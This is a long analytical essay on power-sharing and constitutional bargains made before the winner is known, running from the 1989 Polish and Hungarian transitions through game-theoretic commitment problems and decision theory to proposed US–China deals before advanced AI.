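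It is hard to say whether uncertainty produced this deal. The reserved seats resemble Przeworski's first case, in which the stronger side writes rules to suit itself. The Senate veto looks more like insurance, but it protected the side that everyone expected to be in the minority. The national list suggests that the communists were overconfident as well as uncertain, since leaders who saw a real danger of losing would hardly have left out a rule for replacing candidates who lost. If they had known their true support, they might have refused to hold the election. Like uncertainty, mistaken confidence can lead a party to agree to a free vote, but a party that expects to win has less reason to protect the loser.

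### Hungary's talks

Hungary's communists began formal talks with the opposition in June 1989, about a week after the first round of the Polish election. They had seen Poland's communists lose, and opposition candidates won several Hungarian by-elections during the summer. But Hungary's communist reformers were better liked than Poland's communists, and the party thought the most popular reformer, Imre Pozsgay, could win an early presidential election. The opposition was split into several parties, none of which knew how much support it had.

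The agreement of September 1989 set up a fully free election with no reserved seats. It combined 176 single-member districts with 210 seats filled from party lists. This mix was a compromise between parties that hoped to gain from well-known local candidates and parties that had few of them. The agreement also led to a constitutional court that anyone could ask to review a law. Two opposition parties refused to sign, partly because they thought that an early presidential election would make Pozsgay president. They forced a referendum and narrowly won it, so the parliamentary election came first.

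The communists' successor party, the Socialists, won only 33 of the 386 seats in 1990. The largest party from the former opposition won 164 and soon made a pact with its main rival, which got the presidency in return for agreeing to reduce the number of laws that needed a two-thirds majority. So the winners changed the rules once they knew the result, but they needed the consent of a party outside the government.

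The court then worked much as Ginsburg's theory suggests. In 1992 it struck down a law that would have reopened the prosecution of crimes from the communist era. The ruling protected the Socialists and other members of the old regime after they had lost power. The Socialists returned to government in 1994 with a majority of the seats, and the following year the court struck down parts of their spending cuts.

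Hungary's rules protected whoever lost, while most of Poland's protected one named side. This fits the idea that parties choose more even-handed rules when they know less about who will win. But the Hungarian communists may also have given up on reserved seats because the Polish result had weakened their bargaining position.

A later change in Hungary is better evidence that knowledge of who is stronger matters. In 2010 the party Fidesz and its small ally won 263 of the 386 seats, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. They adopted a new constitution in 2011, ended the rule that anyone could petition the constitutional court, and limited the court's power to review budget and tax laws. They also increased the number of judges from 11 to 15, which let them appoint four more. Ginsburg's measure would count the extra judges as a sign of a stronger court, so it can mislead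 when a government adds judges of its own choosing.

### Inferring beliefs from results

The theory is about what drafters believed, but most of the evidence is about what happened to them afterwards. Ginsburg generally measures party strength by the first election after the constitution, which he calls an imperfect reflection of the earlier situation. A researcher using the election result for Poland in 1989 would conclude that Solidarity had been the obvious favourite, though the negotiators had not expected it to be.

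The seat gap between the two largest parties can be a misleading guide to who controlled the drafting of a constitution, because the two may be allies. In the parliament that adopted Poland's 1997 constitution, the two largest parties were only 39 seats apart, but they governed together and held 303 of the 460 seats. Several right-wing parties had won votes but no seats at the previous election. *Let's Do It Differently*, a chapter on constitutional design in Poland, classes the 1997 constitution as "constitutional opportunism", meaning that temporary political advantages shaped it.

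Drafters may also accept limits on power when they know who will win. During South Africa's negotiations in the early 1990s, nearly everyone expected the African National Congress to win the first election open to all races, and it took 252 of 400 seats in 1994. The interim constitution still created a strong constitutional court and guaranteed cabinet posts to any party with at least 20 seats that wanted them. The ruling National Party expected to lose, but it controlled the government and the army during the talks and could refuse to hand over power. This gave it enough bargaining power to obtain the protection that Przeworski expected to result from uncertainty about who would win.

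### Putting the veil back

The drafters' uncertainty disappears once people start governing, but a constitution can create new uncertainty for the people who make later decisions. Vermeule calls provisions that do this veil rules. They leave a decision-maker unsure who will benefit from a decision, whereas rules against conflicts of interest make sure that the decision-maker won't benefit from it.

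One method is to require that laws be general and apply only to future acts. Both requirements are needed, because legislators voting on a general law that punishes everyone who has ever stolen know whether they and their friends have stolen anything. If a law instead punishes future thefts by one named person, everyone knows its target. The American constitution bans retrospective criminal laws and laws that declare named people guilty without a trial.

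Another method is to delay a decision's effect. In the earlier example, a two-year delay would remove the 20 units that the governing party was sure to gain from a partisan rule. The party would then be choosing only for years in which it was as likely to be in opposition as in government, so it would prefer the neutral rule if it was risk-averse. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. Members who expect to lose their seats have the strongest reason to vote for an immediate rise but gain nothing from a delayed one. The delay creates little uncertainty for other members, because most who stand again are re-elected.

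Random selection would create uncertainty most directly. A legislature could, for example, assign its members to districts by lot. Vermeule finds almost nothing of this kind in American constitutional law, though courts use lotteries to choose juries and panels of judges. He suggests that constitutional designers who prize reason may be uncomfortable leaving decisions to chance.

Making decisions long-lasting is a weaker method. A court that expects its rulings to bind future cases has a reason to be even-handed, but it can avoid setting a precedent by limiting a ruling to the case at hand. The Supreme Court did this in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. Later judges can also reinterpret or overturn a ruling they dislike, and if today's majority expects that, it gains little by being moderate.

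Veil rules also have drawbacks. They can hide information people need to make good decisions. A ten-year delay before any law took effect would make legislators more impartial, but the country would always live under laws written for conditions ten years earlier. Vermeule puts more weight on a second drawback, the loss of what the American founders called "energy". People who can't tell whether they will benefit from a project have less reason to start it. He uses this to explain why the American constitution has many veil rules for Congress and few for the president, since the founders feared an overactive legislature and wanted an active executive. He offers this as an interpretation of the text and doesn't claim to have shown that the founders planned it.

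In principle, drafters could delay a whole constitution until none of them could predict who would govern under it. Vermeule cites the political theorist Jon Elster, who thinks this is utopian and probably undesirable. Countries tend to write constitutions in a crisis, when they need one quickly.

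## Keeping the deal once the winner is known

Most of Poland's Round Table agreement lasted less than two years, and Hungary's 1989 rules lost much of their force once a single party won enough seats to rewrite them. The value of an early deal depends on how much of it is still kept after the winner is known. A court can make Ruth pay Omar after the toss, but few courts can make a government or a great power keep its side of a deal. Without such a court, the winner needs its own reason to keep the deal.

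### When the winner will need the loser again

Suppose two parties share one unit of revenue each year. At the start of every year, a fair coin toss decides which of them could seize all of it. Each party's utility for the year is the square root of what it gets. If they always split the unit evenly, each has a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71, every year. If the winner of the toss always takes everything, each has a utility of 1 in half the years and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5.

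A discount factor, δ, measures how much a party cares about the future. Utility next year is worth δ times as much to it as the same utility now. Suppose that a party that seizes the unit loses the other's cooperation for good. The winner of this year's toss then does better by sharing if

√0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of sharing forever, and the right side is the value of taking the whole unit now and getting an average of 0.5 a year afterwards. The condition holds if δ is at least 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

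Most governments are probably patient enough to pass this test if power is decided every year. The test is harder to pass if each toss decides who holds power for longer. A party with a discount factor of 0.95 a year will share if each toss decides this for ten years, but not if it does so for eleven.

Less patient parties can still share something. The table shows the most the winner would leave the loser under a rule that stays the same every year.

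| Discount factor | Loser's share | Each party's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 22% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 0.59 or more | 50% | 0.71 |

A self-enforcing deal therefore tends to become less equal before it fails. At a discount factor of 0.5, the winner keeps 64 per cent, but the parties still get nearly all the benefit of an even split.

Patience matters less than whether power changes hands. Let *q* be the chance that the party in power this year is also in power next year. An even split then requires

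δ ≥ 0.586/(1 − 0.414 × (2q − 1)).

If *q* is 75 per cent, the discount factor must be at least 0.74. This minimum rises to 0.88 at 90 per cent and about 0.99 at 99 per cent. If the first winner keeps power forever, no amount of patience is enough. The winner gets a payoff of 1 every year by seizing the unit and 0.71 by sharing it, and the loser will never be able to share in return or punish the winner. This is the situation in Forethought's example of two great powers, where the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

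### Compromise between governing parties

Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998) studied a more general version of the yearly toss in *A Theory of Political Compromise*. Two parties divide a fixed amount each period, and the party in power has the final say. Its power can be strong or weak, and its strength in one period affects its likely strength in the next. The parties can't sign a binding agreement, so each restrains itself only because it expects the other to do the same later.

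The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that a governing party's share depends on its past as well as its present strength. Suppose two governments each hold 55 of 100 seats. One held 70 seats earlier in its time in office, and the other has just come to power. The first gets a larger share. When it held 70 seats, it was better placed to take everything, so it needed a better offer to stay in the deal. Both parties dislike large swings in what they get, so the other party gives up least by spreading that offer over later periods, when the government may be weaker.

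Dixit and his colleagues also find that supermajority rules, which stop a governing party from acting without a large majority, can lead to less compromise. Something similar can happen in the yearly toss. Suppose a constitution guarantees the loser 10 per cent of the unit. A winner who breaks the deal can then take only 90 per cent, but future losses also harm it less because it will still get 10 per cent. The second effect is larger here, so the discount factor needed for an even split rises from 0.59 to 0.76. With a discount factor of 0.6, the parties would split the unit evenly without the guarantee. With the guarantee, the winner will leave the loser at most about 22 per cent, and each party's average utility falls from 0.71 to 0.68.

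The guarantee does help if the parties are very impatient. At a discount factor of 0.2, a loser without it would get only 5 per cent. So constitutional protection for losers, such as the courts Ginsburg describes as insurance, is most useful where the parties don't expect to deal with each other for long.

The yearly toss also assumes that nothing a party does in office changes what is left to divide later, but governments can reduce it by borrowing. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* models parties that alternate in office and are tempted to overspend. Fiercer competition for office helps them agree on restraint when they can't borrow, but can make the agreement impossible to sustain when they can, because a party that expects to lose office soon can spend its successor's money.

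### When one side is about to become stronger

A party that is weak now but will soon be strong can't make a believable promise to be generous later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses this to explain why states fight wars even when some peaceful division would leave both better off.

His argument applies when two sides divide a stream of benefits over time and can't commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure an expected share of the stream, but using force destroys some of the benefits. The share each side could secure by force changes over time.

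Suppose the stream is one unit a year and both states have a discount factor of 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The first state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on.

If they fight now, the first state can expect 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 and the second 0.7 × 16 = 11.2. The total is 16, so peace creates a surplus of 4. Both would prefer peace if the second state got 57 per cent of every year's unit, which would be worth 11.4 to it and leave 8.6 for the first state. But next year the first state could expect 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 from fighting, so it would demand at least 48 per cent. It can therefore believably offer at most the whole of this year's unit and 52 per cent of each later one. That is worth 10.88 to the second state, less than the 11.2 it expects from war now, so it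 prefers to attack while it still has the advantage.

Powell's general condition for this breakdown is

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

where *B* is the value of the whole stream and M₁ and M₂ are the amounts that the two sides can secure by force. The left side measures how much the first state's power is about to grow, and the right side is the surplus from peace. In the example, the left side is 0.95 × 9.6 − 4.8 = 4.32, which is more than 4. If the first state's chance of winning rose by three percentage points a year instead, the left side would never exceed half a unit. The second state could then collect its compensation along the way.

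*The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), an earlier paper by Powell, gives the general proof and shows that the same mechanism underlies models of coups, civil wars and other costly uses of power. In his 2006 paper, Powell extends the argument to surprise attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates gives that advantage to its rival, which has the same effect as a sudden shift in power.

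Powell argues that secrets are a poor explanation for long wars, though he doesn't deny that they can cause wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the two sides usually had a good idea of each other's strength. Learning can also make war more likely. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to try to satisfy him. It went to war after it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

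Powell's result means that the rivals Forethought describes must keep their deal intact while one side pulls ahead, as well as sign it early. Keeping it is hardest when power shifts quickly. An outside enforcer could make the winner keep its word, and some writers hope that AI systems could eventually enforce treaties this way. Without an enforcer, the parties could try to slow the shift, or hand over some of the shared resources before it happens.

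### Leaving the group after a lucky draw

Villagers in poor countries often insure each other informally, but the luckiest members can refuse to pay. In *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, Barr and Genicot (2008) tested the effect of that option with a field experiment in rural Zimbabwe. People could form groups that pooled the proceeds of a gamble. Some groups were binding, while others let members leave with their winnings after seeing how their own gamble had turned out. An earlier analysis, *Risk pooling and limited commitment* (Barr 2003), covers 678 people in 23 villages.

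As the theory of early deals predicts, people shared less risk when nobody outside the group enforced the agreement, but they still shared some. Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps (2008), in *Risk Sharing Relations and Enforcement Mechanisms*, distinguish three things that can keep someone in a group: outside enforcement, the person's own scruples and the threat of exclusion by others. Nobody who was free to leave faced outside enforcement, but some had scruples and some faced the threat of exclusion.

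More surprisingly, Barr and Genicot found that sharing could be more common when members couldn't see who had left. If other people's disapproval keeps members in line, hiding departures should reduce sharing. One explanation they give for the finding is that punishing a neighbour hurts the punisher too. People may prefer not to join a group with visible departures because they might have to quarrel with a defector, or face pressure to do so. Another is that people know they may give in to the temptation to leave on the day, and want to avoid the punishment that would follow.

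Barr and Genicot compared the groups in the experiment with real risk-sharing networks in a few of the villages and concluded that their results are relevant to everyday arrangements. But the villagers were neighbours before and after the game, so the results are weak evidence about the behaviour of strangers, or of states that can leave a treaty without facing the other parties in daily life.

### Keeping a promise by reasoning alone

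All of these arrangements give the winner something to gain by sharing or something to lose by not sharing. Some philosophers and decision theorists think a rational agent might keep the deal without any such incentive.

In Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment, the counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks you for the $100. You know that paying will gain you nothing now. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0.

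Ruth is in a similar position after she wins 100 units. Suppose that Omar, had he won, would have shared with her only if he predicted that she would have shared with him. Before the toss, a policy of sharing was worth 7.91 to her and a policy of keeping everything was worth 7.5. After the toss, she would give up 37.5 units by sharing and get nothing in return.

A conventional decision-maker refuses in both cases. If she foresees this, she may look for a way to bind herself, but without one she gets no deal. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that she has a better option, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that is best as a whole and then carries it out because she adopted it, even when a fresh calculation would favour dropping it. He defended this on the practical ground that someone who can do it will do better over time, by her own standards, than someone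 who can't. The usual objection is that once Ruth has won, that benefit is in the past, and she still has to explain why a past plan should make her give up 37.5 units now.

Resolute choice also requires Ruth to have made a plan. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because it follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, even if it has never considered the question before. It would pay the $100 and share the 100 units.

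In both cases, someone else has to be able to predict what the agent would do. In the mugging, the predictor only has to be right 55 per cent of the time, because the prize is ten times the payment. Omar has to predict Ruth correctly at least 86 per cent of the time for a policy of sharing to be best for her. If he knows nothing about how she reasons, her policy can't influence his, so even an updateless Ruth keeps her units.

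Agents that can read each other's code could avoid this guesswork. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical. If Ruth and Omar both adopt this program before the toss, the winner shares. Neither needs an unusual theory of rationality, because adopting the program is an ordinary commitment that causes the other to cooperate. But both have to adopt it in time, and each has to know that the code they read is the code the other will run.

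### What an updateless agent gives up

Updateless agents who can recognise each other seem to have no reason to fear news about who is stronger. When the coin lands, an updateless Ruth learns which of two situations she is in and does what she would have wanted, before the toss, to do in that situation. She can act on the news without breaking her agreement with Omar. On this view, anyone who avoids information to protect a deal has misunderstood what it means to be updateless.

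Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of such agents, replies that this only moves the problem to the agent's prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior. If those beliefs were poor, the policy is poor too, and an agent that sticks to it gives up the benefit of everything it has learned since.

Suppose Ruth believed before the toss that the coin was fair, and later learns that it was weighted to give her the 100 units 90 per cent of the time. An even pool was then a bad policy for her, since her average utility without it would have been 9.5. If she sticks to her first beliefs, she is keeping a promise based on a mistake. If she corrects them, an even pool stops being worthwhile once her chance of winning exceeds about 58 per cent, and seeing the coin land in her favour raises that chance to 100 per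 cent.

Ruth could reply that she will consider news about how the coin was made but not about how it landed. This works for a coin but is harder when two states race to develop a technology, because an early lead is evidence both about the odds they faced at the start and about who is winning.

The same problem arises with mathematical facts. The predictor could replace the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. Someone who expects to play that game has a reason not to work out the digit, but knowing more mathematics is useful in other ways. Soto argues that any piece of information could present this choice between the benefit of knowing it and the benefit of keeping to a policy. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't solve this, because the decision will depend on what the agent has learned. He thinks very capable agents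 may find that most kinds of knowledge are safe, but he sees no guarantee that they will find this out before committing to something foolish.

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt at a compromise. The agent still ignores ordinary evidence when it chooses its policy. But if it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it works out what prior it should have had and chooses the best policy according to that prior.

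Suppose Alice is playing Chicken against a driver who can predict her, and she has resolved never to swerve. Her payoff is -10 if they crash and -1 if she swerves. She expects the other driver to foresee her resolve and swerve, but he keeps coming. She now considers for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. If she thinks she should have given more than a 10 per cent probability to his being one of them from the beginning, her resolution was a mistake by her own standards, so she swerves.

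An ordinary driver who knows how Alice reasons can exploit this by keeping going on purpose to put the thought into her head. The idea's developers accept this weakness because Alice would have made the same choice if she had thought of everything at the start. They also prove that no version can both always follow the best policy under the revised prior and be safe from such tricks. Critics worry that agents would compete to plant ideas in each other's minds, creating another kind of commitment race.

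Being updateless doesn't end ordinary commitment races either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two updateless agents still have a reason to ignore each other's demands.

### Deals between agents who never meet

Some writers extend this reasoning to agents who can't communicate. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains civilisations too distant to contact, whose members reason much as people do here but have different goals. If two agents reason in the same way, one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. An agent who gives some weight to the other's goals therefore has reason to expect the same in return. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

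Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this kind of cooperation as a bargaining problem in which each agent knows its own goals but has only beliefs about everyone else's. One of his examples has two types of agent. Each can spend its resources on either type's goals, and the benefit grows with the square root of the amount spent, so returns diminish.

Suppose everyone has one unit to spend, and each agent thinks that any other agent has a probability *b* of being the other type. If everyone spends a share *s* on the other type's goals, an agent's expected benefit from each other agent is

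(1 − b)√(1 − s) + b√s.

The best value of *s*, and the gain compared with no cooperation, depend heavily on *b*:

| Chance that another agent has the other goals | Share each gives to the other goals | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

When *b* is 50 per cent, the gain equals the two parties' gain from sharing after the yearly toss. As *b* falls, the gain falls roughly with the square of *b*. Stuart Armstrong named this the double decrease, because a lower *b* makes each agent less likely to benefit from any gift and also makes the agents give less. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly under logarithmic utility.

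The agents also need a way to choose the same compromise without talking. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, because it follows from plausible principles and so might stand out to all of them. He shows that it can be a dependency equilibrium, meaning that each agent's choice is best when the agent treats that choice as evidence about what the others will do. But he also proves that every outcome that is better for all the agents than their ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore be rational in this sense, but the agents still can't tell from this which of many compromises to expect.

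Ruth and Omar's bargaining positions follow from the coin, but agents who never negotiate have no obvious "no deal" outcome. They could use the outcome if each ignored the others, or the outcome if each acted to improve its bargaining position, and the two can lead to different compromises. Another problem is that some agents may do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein finds cases where the Nash solution isn't stable against such breakaway groups. In some cases no compromise is stable, because cooperation between two agents would leave a third worse off than if nobody cooperated.

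The argument depends on how strongly one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Agreeing on a theory of rationality isn't enough to make that evidence strong, since the agents may still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence.

Each of these agents already knows its goals, so none is behind a veil. Armstrong made this explicit in his analysis of such trades by assuming that an agent has no duty towards values it might have held but doesn't. It should serve other goals only if agents who actually hold them may give something back. He warned that dropping this assumption could change the analysis completely, perhaps until every agent served the same average of all the goals anyone might have had.

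Suppose a coin toss once decided whether everyone in the universe would love art or mathematics, and it landed on art. No lovers of mathematics exist, so Armstrong's agents devote all their resources to art. An agent that was updateless about its own values would devote half to mathematics, because a promise to split made before the toss would have benefited both goals. It would do this even though the people on the other side of the deal never existed. Anyone who argues that Ruth should honour the pool has to explain where such obligations stop.

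### Traders who bid as if they didn't know their role

A person who knows her position might also reason as if she didn't, because she thinks it right. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, models two traders. Before learning who will sell and who will buy, each decides what price they would ask as a seller and what they would pay as a buyer. Each cares partly about their own payoff and partly about what would happen if the other trader behaved the same way. The weight on the second consideration is κ, a number between 0 and 1.

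Suppose a bicycle is worth 40 to its seller and 100 to the buyer. They name prices at the same time and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If each trader expects the other to ask 120 as a seller and to pay at most 20 as a buyer, neither can gain by changing their own prices, so selfish traders may fail to trade. A trader with even a little moral concern would rather ask 60 as a seller and pay 60 as a buyer. She still can't trade with the other person, so she loses nothing by the change, but two people who acted as she does would gain 60 between them. Rivero-Wildemauwe proves that any degree of moral concern κ above 0 and below 1 rules out the equilibria without trade, even if only one of the two traders has it.

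This also works with some kinds of private information. If the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the item, or the buyer doesn't know its quality, the slightest moral concern is enough for every trade to happen, provided that every trade is worth making. Altruism is less effective. A seller who cared about the buyer's payoff would have to give it at least a quarter of the weight she gives her own before she accepted 20 for the bicycle.

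A small κ isn't enough when some trades are wasteful. If a low-quality item costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer, the seller can still profit by passing it off as a good one. Rivero-Wildemauwe finds that only traders with a high κ give up that profit. The same reasoning applies to Ruth and Omar's pool, where the winner gives up a lot by sharing. Ruth would share only if κ were at least 0.72, even if she judged every policy as though she hadn't seen the coin.

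## Power-sharing agreements before advanced AI

Forethought's example of two great powers comes from a debate about what people should settle before AI becomes much more capable than they are. Many who expect this to happen soon think the biggest political decisions should wait, because people will understand them better later and have better AI to advise them. Supporters of early deals think an agreement to share power is an exception.

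### A guaranteed fifth or a chance of everything

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems able to do research could cause an intelligence explosion, compressing a century of technological progress into less than ten years. It accepts that later systems should handle many of the resulting problems. But some opportunities will have passed by then, including the chance to agree to share power while nobody knows who will hold it.

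In their example, the United States and China promise that whichever builds superintelligence first, AI far more capable than any human, will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would rather be sure of 20 per cent of future power and resources than have a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Once one has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

If the parties are risk-averse, the guarantee can be worth far more to them than the gamble. Under the square-root rule, a country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything would settle for a guaranteed 4 per cent, and its rival, with an 80 per cent chance, for 64 per cent. That leaves almost a third of the total to bargain over.

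MacAskill and Moorhouse add that cooperation might make the total larger, for example by preventing a destructive race. A country would do better with 40 per cent of 100 units than with 60 per cent of 50. They also suggest that a leading country could develop AI more slowly if its rivals accepted its lead, which they might do if it could credibly promise to share the benefits.

They make a similar argument about power within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will do more to keep that power, and it may be too late to restrain them. One advantage of the domestic deal is that courts and elections already exist to enforce it. But the heads of AI companies and governments may already think they have a good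 chance of being in the small group that takes control, and they are the people best placed to block a rule against it.

AI researchers could lose their bargaining position in a similar way. Companies need them now, so researchers could jointly refuse to work for any firm or government that crossed certain limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of this influence to disappear once AI can do the research.

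### Shares, totals and moral questions

Moorhouse developed the idea in a 2026 paper from Forethought, a research organisation. The paper's example of two great powers concerns how rivals divide a total. The paper also describes deals about how large the total will be and about which moral views are correct. None of these deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds.

A deal can also be about the size of the total. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with equal odds. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob values units by their logarithm. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if there is a boom and that she will pay him 8 if there isn't. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 units. Bob's average falls, but he values his new prospects as much as 35.5 guaranteed units, up from 31.6. If they had known beforehand whether there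 would be a boom, whichever of them had to pay would have had no reason to sign.

A deal about morality works in a similar way. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben agrees about the odds but values his resources equally either way. Each has 50 units. Ben promises Ava all of his units if the theory proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do nearly doubles.

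Ava can't do much better than that with Ben, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market she could buy more, but her expected impact would rise at most about ninefold, and less than tenfold even if the theory made resources a million times as valuable. This is because the best she can do is stake everything on an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening.

Somebody would have to decide whether the theory was correct. Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben could choose a future AI model as arbiter, agree on the exact question and the date, and cancel the deal if the model reached no firm conclusion. They would have to trust that the model's developer hadn't built in an answer.

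Courts could enforce private deals if people staked wealth they already owned. Future windfalls are harder to trade because, in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If governments one day gave every citizen a valuable claim on resources in space, today's wealth might be tiny by comparison, and so might any deal backed by it.

### Making a great power keep its word

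No court can enforce a deal between two great powers, and a winner that will never need the loser again has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought considers several ways to hold the powers to a deal.

Rival powers could grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. This works only if both are patient, each can see what the other is building, and no single act of cheating can be decisive. Suppose a power needs 1.5 times its rival's capability to win outright, and both have agreed to double their capability every two years. If one secretly doubles every year instead, it reaches that lead after about 14 months, so yearly inspections should catch it in time. If an intelligence explosion made everything happen eight times as fast, the cheater would need less than two months.

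Each side must also remain able to hurt the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles for this reason. *The IAEA Solution* analyses another self-enforcing bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the size of the gap between leader and laggard determines whether this bargain can prevent a race.

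A more modest treaty could cover only the resources that would be useful in the next 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But if one power is much stronger by the time of the new talks, the new terms will favor it. Both powers may also race to be stronger when the treaty expires. A temporary treaty therefore works best if the balance of power changes slowly.

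AI might let each power bind itself to a deal. A power could give an AI system control of weapons and instruct it to retaliate against any breach, even if retaliation no longer served a purpose. It could also let the system damage its own side if its own side broke the deal. Each power would have to verify that the other's system worked as described and had no hidden override. The systems would have to be extremely reliable. If one had a 1 per cent chance each year of acting on a false alarm, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 years would be about 18 per cent.

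The powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as a military force run by AI and strong enough to stop either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled both sides. Forethought hopes that the two powers could jointly design AI systems that nobody could tamper with and whose motives both could check, but researchers can't yet reliably verify an AI system's motives. The powers could also merge some of their functions so that breaking apart would hurt both. Members of the European Union, for example, share a trade policy, and many share a currency.

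Rivals have to sign before they know who will win, but the technology for enforcing the deal may not be ready until later. Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would work, though it is more hopeful than not. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that it would be dangerous to count on such deals, because powerful parties have often broken their promises.

Forethought argues that a deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. Suppose the two powers have even odds and agree to split the total equally, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that the winner will comply. Under the logarithmic rule, the deal is still worth about 707 guaranteed units to each, compared with 100 for no deal. This assumes that both are equally trustworthy. If only the first power would keep its promise, the deal is worth about 71 units to it, so it would do better not to sign.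 Each power therefore needs reliable evidence about whether the other will comply.

### Deciding too soon

Forethought mainly worries that people will sign deals before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who sold claims on future resources before an intelligence explosion might make a similar mistake, and might not be able to earn the money back if AI had taken over most work.

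The people who sold their vouchers were wrong from the start about what the vouchers were worth. Losing a fair bet isn't this kind of mistake, because the bet was still worth making at the time.

Forethought proposes several safeguards. People might have to pass a test showing that they understand a deal before signing it. A court or an AI system could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known. Society could also cap the share of their future resources that people may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent. All of these would block some good deals, and a strict test could shut out many people who wanted to insure themselves.

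A cap may sacrifice less of the benefit of sharing than it seems to. Forethought suggests a cap for individuals, but the example of the two great powers illustrates its effect. If the winner had to hand over only 10 per cent of its 10,000 units, the loser would have 1,001 units instead of 1. Under either the logarithmic or the square-root rule, this would preserve about 59 per cent of the benefit of an even split, because the first units matter most to a party that would otherwise have almost nothing.

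Cancellation is riskier because a winner will always want to argue that the deal was a mistake. A 10 per cent chance that a judge would wrongly release the winner from an even split would cut the deal's value to each power beforehand from 5,000 units to about 3,400 under the logarithmic rule, or 4,700 under the square-root rule.

Readers suggested alternatives in the comments on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why people shouldn't let wiser successors write most of a deal if they can trust a future judge to cancel a bad one. The parties would agree now only on general principles of exchange. He also suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any Forethought describes.

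His proposal would reduce the danger of locking in bad terms, but it makes the choice of successors crucial. If the winner appoints them, the loser may have only a vague promise. A promise of 40 per cent is easier to check than a promise to be fair. The parties could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing each side a minimum share and leaving the rest to later judgment.

### Two blocs, one system or none

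Forethought thinks a world with two leading powers would probably be better than a world with one. A commenter, OscarD, worried that two blocs might go to war, threaten each other or waste resources competing for territory in space. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligent system together and each have some influence over its decisions.

He also suggested that they could agree on a process of moral reflection and let the system act on the conclusions. Each side presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values. If each is 80 per cent sure of this, both will expect more from the joint system than from an even split. Overconfidence usually makes deals harder to reach, but here it would help. At least one side would later be disappointed, however, so the deal would hold only if that side had already given up the power to withdraw.

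A joint system could also enforce its own terms without a separate enforcer. But the two countries would have to trust one untested design completely, with no rival system to fall back on if it failed.

Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, he would much prefer them to agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to build it safely. They could decide later what it should do.

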